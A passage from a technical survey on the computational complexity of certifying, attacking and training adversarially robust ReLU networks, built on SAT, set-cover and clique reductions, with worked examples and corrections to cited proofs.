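This is f with K = 1, shifted up by n/2. Their query restricts the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 and requires the output to be exactly n/2. If any input were a fraction, the first sum would be below n/2 and no other term could make up the difference. If any clause were false, the second sum would lower the output. This is enough for their proof because the query requires an exact value. The argument for K = 1 also shows that the output is at most n/2 − 1 for every unsatisfiable formula. This leaves a gap of 1 between the two cases, and a classifier can have its threshold there.

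### From the score to a classifier

Let a classifier output class A if f is above −½ and class B otherwise. A network with one score per class can implement this rule by giving A the score f and B the constant score −½.

At the input (½, …, ½), each binary test is −½ and no clause incurs a penalty, so f is −Kn/2. With at least three variables and K at least 1, f is at most −1.5, and the classifier outputs B. The L∞ ball of radius ½ around this point is the cube of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1.

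If the formula is unsatisfiable, f is at most −1 throughout the ball, so the classifier always answers B and is locally robust. If the formula is satisfiable, f is 0 at every satisfying assignment, so the classifier answers A there and each such assignment is an adversarial example. The classifier is therefore robust around (½, …, ½) with radius ½ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for certifying robustness would also recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly, which is a coNP-complete problem.

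*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same ball, with a network whose output is 0 at the centre. The output's maximum over the ball is a known number n if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 if it isn't. One of the paper's robustness questions is whether the output can rise by more than n − ½, which it can exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The paper proves that checking robustness in ReLU networks is coNP-complete under each of several definitions.

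The penalty construction allows all real inputs in the ball, unlike Marro and Lombardi's construction with step gadgets. It doesn't have to round fractional inputs, because they can raise the score above the threshold only if a satisfying assignment exists.

### Four clauses on two variables

A small example with two-literal clauses shows the penalties at work:

(x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂).

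Every assignment makes exactly one clause false. Each variable occurs four times, so K = 4 is large enough, and the score is

f(x) = 4(|x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The formula simplifies if we write a for |x₁ − ½| and b for |x₂ − ½|. The four clause penalties then add up to twice the larger of a and b, which leaves

f = −4 + 2 · (larger of a and b) + 4 · (smaller of a and b).

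Both a and b are at most ½ in the ball, so the maximum of f there is −4 + 1 + 2 = −1, which f reaches only at the four corners. The classifier therefore outputs B everywhere in the ball and is robust.

If we remove the last clause, (not x₁ or not x₂), and keep K = 4, the assignment (1, 1) makes the remaining three clauses true.

| Input | f with four clauses | f with three clauses |
|---|---|---|
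| (½, ½) | −4 | −4 |
| (1, ½) | −3 | −2.5 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

The score at (1, 1) is now 0, above the threshold of −½, so (1, 1) is an adversarial example. Some nearby points also give the answer A, such as (x, x) when x is above 15/16. These points cover 0.625% of the square, and the share shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows. With 20 variables, the region around any one satisfying corner takes up less than one part in 10²⁴ of the ball, even for K = 1, so random sampling has practically no chance of finding it.

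The example illustrates the method but doesn't prove hardness, since a fast algorithm exists for formulas with two literals per clause. That proof needs three-literal clauses. The eight clauses on x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three-literal counterpart of this example, and their maximum is also −1.

### Other centres and radii

A radius of ½ is enormous for an image classifier, where ε = 8/255 is a common choice. To move the construction to a ball of radius ε around a point c, we replace each xᵢ with

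½ + (zᵢ − cᵢ)/(2ε),

where z is the new input. As zᵢ goes from cᵢ − ε to cᵢ + ε, this expression goes from 0 to 1. The substitution needs no extra neurons, because the first layer can absorb it into its weights and biases. The classifier is then robust at c with radius ε exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

The input weights grow by a factor of 1/(2ε), which is about 16 for ε = 8/255 and 500 for ε = 0.001. The reduction remains efficient because even a very large weight takes only a few digits to write.

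Alternatively, we can keep the weights small and accept a smaller gap between the scores. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If we multiply the whole score and the threshold by 2ε, the large factor in the first layer therefore cancels. With dᵢ = zᵢ − cᵢ, the score becomes

K · Σᵢ (|dᵢ| − ε) − Σⱼ ReLU(−ε − (±d ± d ± d)).

The bracket contains the three variables of clause j, with a plus sign for a plain variable and a minus sign for a negated one. The threshold is now −ε. The classifier gives the same answers as before, and all its input weights are 1 or −1. But the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas shrinks from 1 to 2ε, or about 0.063 for ε = 8/255. For a small ball, the designer must therefore choose between large weights and a narrow gap.

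*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses rescaling to extend Katz and colleagues' result to training methods that search for the worst perturbation. It states that finding the perturbation with the highest loss is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, for any box that lets every coordinate vary. Its short proof omits the step that turns the separate conditions in the original query into a single loss to maximise, which a penalty score like f provides.

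*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) stores all the variables in one real number, whose base-4 digits are 1 for true and 3 for false, so the variables don't need separate inputs either.

### Formulas as tests for verifiers

Formulas with known answers can also expose mistakes in verifiers, as in the competition's SAT ReLU tasks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) built 96 test networks of this kind from formulas with 5 to 144 variables and up to six clauses per variable.

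For the 48 satisfiable formulas, they chose an assignment and generated random clauses that it made true. For the other 48, they started from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁". They then repeatedly picked a clause C and a variable x that didn't occur in it, and replaced C with (C or x) and (C or not x). These two clauses together are equivalent to C, so the formula remains unsatisfiable as it grows.

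Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the clauses and one for the binary tests. The test is x − ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, this is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, or −b(x) in the earlier notation.

Manino and colleagues gave the networks, written as C programs, to eight general-purpose program verifiers, allowing 900 seconds of processor time per task. ESBMC, a tool they help to develop, solved 16 of the 96 tasks and made no mistakes. It solved all 12 tasks with five variables but only four of the 12 with eight variables. A computer can check all 256 assignments of an eight-variable formula almost instantly, so ESBMC was more likely held up by analysing the program's arithmetic than by the difficulty of the logic. Another tool, CBMC, solved 41 tasks but contradicted the known answers on 24 others.

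### Why verification queries belong to NP

To prove that verification queries are NP-complete, we also need a short certificate for every "yes" answer. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which linear piece each neuron is on. For a ReLU network, this is one bit per neuron, active or inactive.

If a neuron has input u and output v, the list replaces v = ReLU(u) with linear constraints:

- for an active neuron, v = u and u ≥ 0;
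- for an inactive neuron, v = 0 and u ≤ 0.

These constraints and the query's own form a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. If a bad input exists, the states of the neurons at that input give a linear program with a solution. Conversely, any solution of the linear program contains a bad input, because the constraints make every neuron behave exactly as a ReLU.

The three-clause example has seven ReLUs, four for the binary tests and three for the clauses, so there are 128 possible lists. One list makes the neurons x₁ − ½ and x₂ − ½ active and all the others inactive. Its constraints reduce to x₁ = x₂, with both at least ½, and the score becomes 4(x₁ + x₂ − 2). If the query requires a score of at least −½ within the ball, the solutions are the points (x, x) with x from 15/16 to 1. These are the adversarial examples on the diagonal, including (1, 1), and the linear program finds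 them even though the certificate contains no input.

The argument covers every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, including those with jumps. A jump requires a strict inequality, such as u < ½, which ordinary linear programs don't allow. Sälzer and Lange add a variable that measures the gap below the boundary and check that it can be positive. ReLU doesn't need this variable because its two pieces agree at 0.

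Queries can also contain "or" without leaving NP, because the certificate can state which alternative holds. The nine queries for a ten-class robustness check can then be combined into one, which is satisfied if any wrong class reaches the score of the correct class. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves NP-completeness for an even broader language, whose formulas can refer to several networks at once.

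The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Trying every list means solving 2ᴺ linear programs for a network with N ReLUs, and only one if the network has no nonlinear neurons. If N is fixed at 10, there are at most 1,024 programs to solve, however many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that queries can be solved in polynomial time whenever the number of nonlinear neurons stays below a fixed limit.

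Katz and colleagues had used the bad input as the certificate in 2017, but their proof did not limit how many digits the input might need.

An input that satisfies a query may no longer satisfy it after being rounded to a few decimals. Suppose that 20 neurons in a row each multiply their input by 3, and the query requires a final output of exactly 1. The only solution is 1/3²⁰, whose decimal expansion never ends, so any rounded version gives a slightly different output. Written as a fraction, the solution is short, with a ten-digit denominator, but we still have to prove that short fractions are always enough. They wouldn't be if neurons could square their inputs, because a query could then require x² = 2, which no fraction solves.

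The missing argument comes from a standard theorem of linear programming. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the program. The linear program for the right list of neuron states is only slightly longer than the original query. So if a bad input exists, there is also one made of fractions whose length is polynomial in the length of the query, and with this limit the certificate from 2017 works as well.

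## How hard is it to attack, certify or train a robust network, and does an approximate answer help?

Certifying that a classifier is robust in one ball is coNP-complete, as the penalty score shows. Marro and Lombardi compare this task with attacking the classifier and with choosing parameters that make it robust. These tasks combine "there is" and "for all" differently, which determines how hard they are in the worst case.

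| Task | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Is there an input in the ball that changes the answer? | NP-complete |
| Certify | Do all inputs in the ball keep the answer? | coNP-complete |
| Train | Are there permitted parameters such that all inputs in the ball keep the answer? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The results concern ReLU classifiers whose inputs have limited precision, and they hold for Lₚ balls with any fixed p above 0, including ∞.

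### Reading bits at one half

Marro and Lombardi also start from the point (½, …, ½) and a ball of radius ½. Their classifier uses a step gadget to convert each coordinate to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. It then evaluates the formula on these bits and outputs class 1 if the formula is true and class 0 if it is false. The exact centre is an exception and always gets class 0. Without this exception, the classifier would convert the centre to the all-false assignment and put it in class 1 whenever that assignment satisfies the formula.

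Every other point in the ball is therefore adversarial exactly when its rounded version satisfies the formula. Only (1, 1) satisfies the three clauses (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), so the adversarial examples for this formula fill a quarter of the square, compared with 0.625% in the penalty construction.

These larger regions make it easy to change the norm. Under the L2 norm (straight-line distance), a ball of radius ½ doesn't reach the corners of the cube, which are at a distance of 5 from the centre when there are 100 variables. It doesn't need to, because the classifier's output depends only on which side of ½ each coordinate is on. Moving each of the n coordinates by ρ changes the input by n^(1/p) · ρ in the Lₚ norm, so a move of ρ = ½ · n^(−1/p) stays within the ball. For 100 variables, ρ is 0.05 under L2 and 0.005 under L1. Representing such small moves takes only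 a few more digits of input precision as n grows.

The precision assumption requires a minimum gap μ between distinct inputs and a fixed limit on the number of bits in each input. The step gadgets need the gap, which also lets the network distinguish the centre from every other allowed input. No continuous network could separate the centre from all other real inputs. The bit limit ensures that an adversarial example is short enough to serve as a certificate, so Marro and Lombardi can prove membership in NP without the linear-programming argument that Sälzer and Lange needed.

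This proof would fail if the inputs could be any real numbers, because coordinates just above ½ would produce fractional bits. The attack problem is still NP-hard for real inputs, since the penalty construction allows them.

### Two slips in the gadgets

The appendix has two mistakes in its definitions, and both also appear in Marro and Lombardi's published conference version. The first is in OR, which the appendix defines as step₁(x + y), where step₁ is the version of the step gadget that already outputs 1 at an input of 0. This "OR" therefore outputs 1 when x = y = 0, so every clause would be true for every assignment and every formula would seem satisfiable. Using step₁(x + y − 1) fixes the mistake, as does using the other version of the gadget, which outputs 1 only above 0. The theorem still holds because the rest of the proof depends only on OR being correct.

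The second mistake is the spacing rule for sums, which fails even when both signals lie on regular grids. For multiples of ½ and multiples of ⅓, the rule gives a spacing of ⅓, but the sums ½ + ⅓ and 0 + 1 are only ⅙ apart.

If all the numbers are fractions, taking a common denominator as the unit repairs this too. Suppose the inputs are multiples of 1/q, and all weights and biases are multiples of 1/D. After L layers, every signal is a multiple of 1/(q · Dᴸ), so different values are at least that far apart. This unit may be tiny, but the number of digits needed to write it grows only in proportion to L, so the construction remains efficient. Marro and Lombardi's network hardly needs the repair, since everything after the first comparison with ½ is a whole number. The repair does not extend to irrational numbers, because they may have no common unit. For example, sums of whole numbers and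 multiples of √2 can come arbitrarily close together.

### There are parameters such that for all inputs

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the yes-or-no problems of the form "there is a y such that for all z, a quick check succeeds", where y and z have limited length. NP contains the simpler problems with no z. In robust training, y is the list of parameters and z is the perturbed input. Checking that a list of parameters is good means certifying robustness, so the list is not a quickly checkable certificate.

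Marro and Lombardi's hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether, in a formula with two groups of variables, some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. They turn the first group into parameters restricted to 0 or 1, and the second into inputs, which the network thresholds at ½. The network is then robust at the centre exactly when the chosen parameters make the formula false for every input.

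Two small formulas with one parameter p and one input x show both outcomes:

- (p or x) and (p or not x). With p = 0, x would have to be both true and false, so the formula is always false and the network is robust.
- (p or x) and (not p or not x). This is true whenever p and x differ. Whichever p the trainer picks, the attacker can pick the opposite x, so no choice of p is robust.

The theorem needs the restriction on parameters because a trainer who could choose every weight freely could set them all to 0 and get a constant classifier, which is robust everywhere. Marro and Lombardi rule this out by making a test of which parameter lists are valid part of the problem. (In their printed definition, validity *implies* robustness, a condition that any invalid list satisfies, but the proof requires a list that is valid *and* robust.) Real training is also restricted, since the network must be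 accurate, but the theorem doesn't show that this particular restriction makes training Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

Training in this sense is strictly harder than attacking if NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe. If they were equal, Σ₂ᵖ would also equal NP. Marro and Lombardi suggest this gap as one reason attackers have so often broken new defences, such as defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. They also mention that an attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while a defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. These advantages could explain the broken defences even without a gap between the complexity classes.

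### Checking each input on arrival

Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that reverses the asymmetry. It leaves the classifier unchanged and attacks every input it receives. If an exact attack finds an input within distance ε that the classifier answers differently, the system flags the original input for a person or a slower model to handle. Otherwise it returns the classifier's answer.

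This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point x′ with a different answer. Then x is also within ε of x′, so the system's own attack on x′ succeeds and the system flags x′.

The small two-input network from the beginning shows how the choice of ε matters. It outputs B only in a thin strip, and no point in the strip is more than 0.0025 from its edge. With ε = 0.01, Counter-Attack flags the whole strip, so an attacker can never get an unflagged B, but it still accepts (0, 0), which is 0.0325 from the strip. With ε = 0.002, the point (0.035, −0.035) in the middle of the strip passes the check, so an attacker who can move each coordinate of (0, 0) by 0.035 can get an unflagged B.

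To beat Counter-Attack with a perturbation larger than ε, an attacker needs an input that gets the same wrong answer as every input within ε of it. This condition again combines "there is" with "for all", in that order, and Marro and Lombardi prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their proof stores two bits in each coordinate. The attacker chooses the first bit by placing the coordinate in the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1. The second bit depends on which of the two quarters in that half contains the coordinate, and ε is large enough to reach both.

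To achieve this reversal, Counter-Attack requires the defender to do an NP-hard computation on every input. Finding an adversarial example for any classifier that runs in polynomial time is a problem in NP, so attacks can be harder than that only if the classifier takes more than polynomial time to run. The reversal is also a worst-case result, and Marro and Lombardi expect that fooling Counter-Attack will be easy in practice if the attacker's radius is much larger than ε.

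Counter-Attack also returns answers only for inputs where the classifier is already robust, so it depends on a good classifier. Tramer (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*, argues that detection and robust classification are nearly equivalent problems if we ignore computing time. One of his results turns a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a slow detector that works up to ε. Counter-Attack shows how the distance can double. If it accepts both the original input and a perturbed input at most 2ε away, their midpoint is within ε of each, so the classifier must give all three the same answer.

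A heuristic attack takes less computation than an exact one, but it isn't guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists. Every input it flags is non-robust, but it may miss others. Conversely, if a method computes a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, every input it accepts is robust, but it may also flag some robust inputs.

### Approximating the distance

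An approximate answer could still be useful. Let r₀ be the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. A verifier might quickly find a radius r that is certainly safe and guarantee that r₀ is at most, say, 2r.

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on such guarantees for the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee that r₀/r is at most (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows. Their abstract gives the factor as 0.99 ln n. The logarithm grows slowly, from about 7 for n = 1,000 to about 14 for n = 1,000,000, but it eventually exceeds every constant, so this result also rules out a guarantee with any constant factor.

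The proof starts from the set-cover problem. Given several sets that together contain n elements, the task is to find the fewest sets that contain them all. The network has one input per set, which is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not, and the starting point is all zeros. Its output is positive if the chosen sets cover every element. With binary inputs, the L1 distance to an adversarial example is the number of chosen sets, so the nearest example gives the smallest cover.

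Real inputs could cheat by choosing half of a set. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. A cover needs two sets, but setting all three inputs to ½ gives every element a total of 1 at a distance of only 1.5. Weng and colleagues prevent this by passing each input u through

−ReLU(δ − u) + ReLU(u − 1 + δ),

which is positive only when u is above 1 − δ. This is the faulty gadget of 2017 with one sign changed. It outputs 0 in the middle of the range, but here the network requires a positive value, so an input of ½ no longer counts. With δ = 0.1, a cover in the example requires two inputs above 0.9, or a distance of more than 1.8. In the proof, δ is 1 divided by the number of sets, so the remaining error disappears as that number grows.

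In the theorem's statement, n is the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements. The network also has neurons for the sets, so the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller when n is the number of neurons.

The logarithm comes from set cover, which a greedy method can solve to within a factor of about ln n. Much larger factors can be ruled out with other networks. One is the penalty classifier with all its inputs clamped to the range from 0 to 1 and ReLU(z − R) added to its score, where z is the first input before clamping and R is a huge number. If the formula is satisfiable, there is an adversarial example at an L∞ distance of ½. If it isn't, the clamped score is at most −1 everywhere, so the classification can change only where z is above R. A polynomial-time method that guaranteed the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within a factor of R would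 therefore solve 3-SAT. R can have as many digits as the formula has clauses, so no such method can guarantee even an exponentially large factor unless P = NP.

Fast bounds can still be useful on particular networks. Weng and colleagues tested their own method, Fast-Lin, on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, using networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example. With two layers of 20 neurons, the certified radius averaged 0.031 and the exact distance 0.078, about 2.5 times as large. With three layers, the ratio was about 3. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the exact distances were unknown, but the nearest adversarial examples found by an attack were on average 16 times as far away as the certified radius.

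### Approximating the highest output

Many verifiers instead bound the highest score that an unwanted class can reach. For these, a useful result is Johan Håstad's theorem about MAX-3SAT, the problem of making as many clauses true as possible. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment makes each clause false with probability ⅛, so some assignment makes at least ⅞ of the clauses true. Håstad proved that doing noticeably better is hard. For every η above 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where no assignment makes more than a fraction ⅞ + η of the clauses true.

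*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* uses this theorem to show that estimating the lowest output of a network is hard. The theorem also applies to the highest output of the penalty network, which has one hidden layer. If we weight each variable's binary test by the number of times the variable occurs, the earlier rounding argument still works, so the maximum over the cube is minus the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. With m clauses, the score is −1.5m at the centre, its lowest value, and never exceeds 0.

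If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum is 0. If every assignment makes at least a fraction ⅛ − η of the m clauses false, the maximum is at most −(⅛ − η)m. A method with error always below half this gap, (1/16 − η/2)m, could tell the two cases apart. Estimating the maximum is therefore NP-hard even with an allowed error of about 4% of the range from −1.5m to 0. Without Håstad's theorem, the gap would be only one clause, so for 1,000 clauses the proof would cover only errors below 0.5 in a range of 1,500.

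Adding one more ReLU strengthens the result. ReLU(1 + f) is 1 when the score f is 0, and 0 when f is −1 or less. The maximum output is 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for an unsatisfiable one, so any method with an error below ½ would solve 3-SAT. This limit can't be improved, since always guessing ½ gives an error of exactly ½. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves the same limit for networks built from a broad family of activation functions.

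Allowing a multiplicative error doesn't help either. An estimate within any factor of the true maximum is 0 when the maximum is 0 and positive when it is positive, so it decides the formula. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, every fast sound verifier must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks.

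A related way to certify robustness uses the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change within a region. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that this constant is also hard to approximate if the exponential time hypothesis holds. A second result by Weng and colleagues, which rules out some algorithms slower than polynomial time, depends on the same hypothesis, but their main theorem assumes only P ≠ NP, so OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 doesn't affect it.

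### Are ordinary networks this hard?

All these proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode a formula. People don't train digit classifiers that way, so worst-case hardness may be weak evidence of how hard these problems are for the networks people use. Fast exact methods also exist for some restricted models. Marro and Lombardi mention a polynomial-time method by Awasthi and colleagues for classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold. It either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example.

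Marro and Lombardi accept that their results are about the worst case, but argue that trained networks can learn functions as complicated as logical formulas, and that robustness involves a "for all" however the network was produced. They add that formulas with "there is" followed by "for all" are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. This argument by analogy also supports the view that practical cases may be easier than the worst case, because satisfiability programs routinely solve very large formulas from industry even though the general problem is NP-complete.

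Learning a robust classifier can be computationally hard even when the examples are drawn at random. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) builds on work by Bubeck and colleagues about tasks where an efficient robust classifier exists and a non-robust one is easy to learn, but a robust one is hard to learn. But these tasks come from cryptography, so they are artificial too.

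Learning a robust classifier is sometimes impossible because the data lack the necessary information. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the correct label is either the first or the second bit of the input, and the two bits are equal in all the data. No number of examples can show which bit determines the label, but flipping one of them makes the two rules disagree. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, an attacker who can flip one bit makes it wrong at least half the time under one of the two rules. This definition of robustness requires the classifier to match an unknown correct rule throughout the ball, whereas Marro and Lombardi only require it to give a constant answer there.

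Measurements on trained networks are more encouraging. In 2023, Marro and Lombardi compared heuristic attacks with an exact MILP-based solver, MIPVerify, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10. They used three network designs per dataset, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, trained in three ways. For each image, they ran seven attacks, one of which just added random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example.

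| Attack settings | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Faster | 4.65% | 2.04% |

The errors were also regular enough that a simple correction could remove much of the overestimate. A straight line fitted to the attack distances predicted the exact distances with an average R² of at least 0.99. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The strong attacks and the exact solver together took about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster.

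These averages leave out the images for which the solver did not find the exact distance, 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR10. Those images were hard for the solver, so the attacks may have done worse on them. The networks were also small and not very accurate. The CIFAR10 networks classified between 32% and 56% of unperturbed images correctly. Even when attacks do well on average, a network could have a thin strip of adversarial examples that every attack misses.

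Exact answers are now possible for some larger networks, especially those trained with verification in mind, such as the certifiable image classifiers in the 2026 competition.

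## Does the hardness remain for very small or narrow networks?

The networks in most of these hardness proofs grow with the formula, since they have one input per variable and at least one neuron per clause. Most limits on only one kind of growth, such as using few inputs or narrow layers, are not enough to keep verification fast. Verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input and four neurons per layer, as long as the number of layers can grow.

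### One layer, few connections and three weights

Sälzer and Lange show that queries are NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In another version, they limit the connections so that each ReLU receives only one signal. Each clause has its own output, which adds up the clause's literals, and the query requires this sum to be at least 1. When the inputs are bits, the sum counts the true literals, so the clauses need no ReLUs. All the ReLUs in this network belong to binary tests, and without these tests the query would be a linear program.

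These gadgets use the weights and biases −1, 0, ½ and 1, which may never occur together in a trained network. Sälzer and Lange therefore prove that queries are still NP-hard if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. With −2, 0 and 3, for example, the binary test becomes

3 − 2 ReLU(−2x) − 2 ReLU(3x),

which is 0 only at x = −¾ and x = ½. These two values stand for false and true. Instead of computing 1 − x for "not x", the network has a second input for each variable, which the query forces to equal −x. As printed, the construction has a slip: the literals reach the OR gadget with the wrong sign, so a true literal doesn't make its clause true. Multiplying each literal by −c once more corrects this without adding a new weight.

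If the query's constraints can combine several signals, the problem remains hard even when the only weights are −c and c, such as −1 and 1. These results for networks with few distinct weights use queries with separate conditions on many outputs, so they don't directly cover robustness checks.

Limiting the total number of ReLUs makes verification easier, because a network with N ReLUs requires solving at most 2ᴺ linear programs. Verification therefore takes polynomial time even if N grows logarithmically with the network's size. In a hard family of networks, the number of ReLUs must grow faster than that, but they can all be in one layer or spread across many narrow layers.

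### Balls of any shape and size

The single-layer proof uses a box of inputs, which leaves open whether verification is easier on other regions. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, rule this out with a network that contains no binary tests. They start from a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, where each edge has a positive or negative whole number as its weight. It is NP-complete to decide whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per node and computes

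f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all edges and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, f is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

If no split has a positive total, fractional inputs can't have a positive score either, because their scores are weighted sums of the scores for binary inputs. Each threshold t splits the nodes into those with inputs above t and the rest. The distance |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the range of thresholds that separate nodes i and j. The score f(x) therefore adds up the totals for all the splits, each weighted by the length of the range of thresholds that produces it.

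For example, take three nodes, with weight 3 on the edge between nodes 1 and 2 and weight −2 on the other two edges. At the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), f is 2.1 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.7. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 separate node 2 from the others, and those between 0.5 and 0.9 separate node 1. The edges cut by each split have a total weight of 3 − 2 = 1, so the two ranges of thresholds contribute 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

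Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score f by the same number. So if the score is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every ball around the origin, and shifting the network extends this to balls centred elsewhere. Froese and colleagues conclude that verification with one hidden layer is coNP-hard for every kind of input region that contains a ball that a computer can locate quickly. Their result covers L2 balls with real inputs, while the penalty construction covers only boxes. However, the score at the centre is exactly at the threshold, and the positive scores shrink with the ball.

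### A fixed number of inputs

A network with few inputs can produce far fewer than 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a line in the plane, and ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In their later paper on parameterized hardness, Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists these regions, divides each one along the switching lines of the next layer, and solves a linear program in every resulting region. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the network's size, which is polynomial if both d and h are fixed.

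The exponent in the running time still grows with the number of inputs, d. One layer of 1,000 neurons can divide a two-dimensional input space into about half a million regions, but a ten-dimensional one into more than 10²³. A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm would be better, because d would affect only a factor multiplying a polynomial with a fixed exponent.

Froese and colleagues found such an algorithm in 2024 for a related problem, deciding whether a layer of ReLUs is injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The problem is coNP-complete in general, but their algorithm runs in (d + 1)ᵈ times polynomial time, where d is the input dimension. For three dimensions the factor is 64, however many neurons the layer has. The algorithm searches for a region where the active neurons don't provide enough independent equations to determine the input. At each step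 it finds at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active, and tries them in turn. Each choice adds an independent equation, and d of them determine the input, so no branch of the search is longer than d steps.

Even with one hidden layer, verification probably has no algorithm whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size, regardless of the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. The problem is therefore at least as hard as finding k nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another, and in every known algorithm for that task, the power of the graph's size grows with k.

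For the proof, Froese and colleagues use graphs whose nodes have k colours, and look for k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined. The network has only one input per colour, so each input has to select one of many nodes. Every node gets a whole number as its label, and the network rewards an input x for being close to a label w with a narrow spike,

ReLU(8u + 1) − 2 ReLU(8u) + ReLU(8u − 1), where u = x − w.

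The spike is 1 when x equals w and falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛. Wider spikes are positive for each pair of inputs whose sum is close to the sum of two joined labels. Different pairs of labels must therefore have different sums. The labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 would fail because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, but 1, 2, 4 and 8 work.

Suppose the red nodes have labels 1 and 2, the blue nodes have labels 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. The input (1, 8) scores 3, with 1 for each node and 1 for the edge, while (1, 4) scores only 2. In general, the highest score equals the number of colours plus the number of pairs of colours if the required group exists, and is at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Fractional inputs can't close this gap. If all the spikes are positive, each input is within ⅛ of a label, so the sum of any two inputs is within ¼ of the sum of their labels, and the edge spike can be positive only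 if those two nodes are joined.

Froese and colleagues also prove that listing the regions is close to the fastest possible method if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Their proof of W[1]-hardness doesn't use that hypothesis.

If the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-hard even with one input. Froese and colleagues store k choices, each from n options, as the k digits of a whole number in base n. The first layers use steep ramps to extract the digits, and the remaining layers check the choices. Inputs that aren't whole numbers can produce fractional digits, but the checking layers give a positive output only if a solution exists, whatever real numbers they receive. Each extraction layer needs about two neurons per option, so the networks get wider as n grows.

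### Many bits in one number

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* also limits the width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Its networks have one input between 0 and 1, and the problem is to decide whether some input gives an output of exactly 0. The paper proves that this is NP-complete at width 4, and at width 3 if only valid encodings of assignments count as inputs.

An encoding stores the truth values of n variables as digits in base 4, using 1 for true and 3 for false:

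x = a₁/4 + a₂/4² + … + aₙ/4ⁿ.

For two variables, the four encodings are:

| Assignment | Base-4 digits | x |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.11 | 5/16 |
| true, false | 0.13 | 7/16 |
| false, true | 0.31 | 13/16 |
| false, false | 0.33 | 15/16 |

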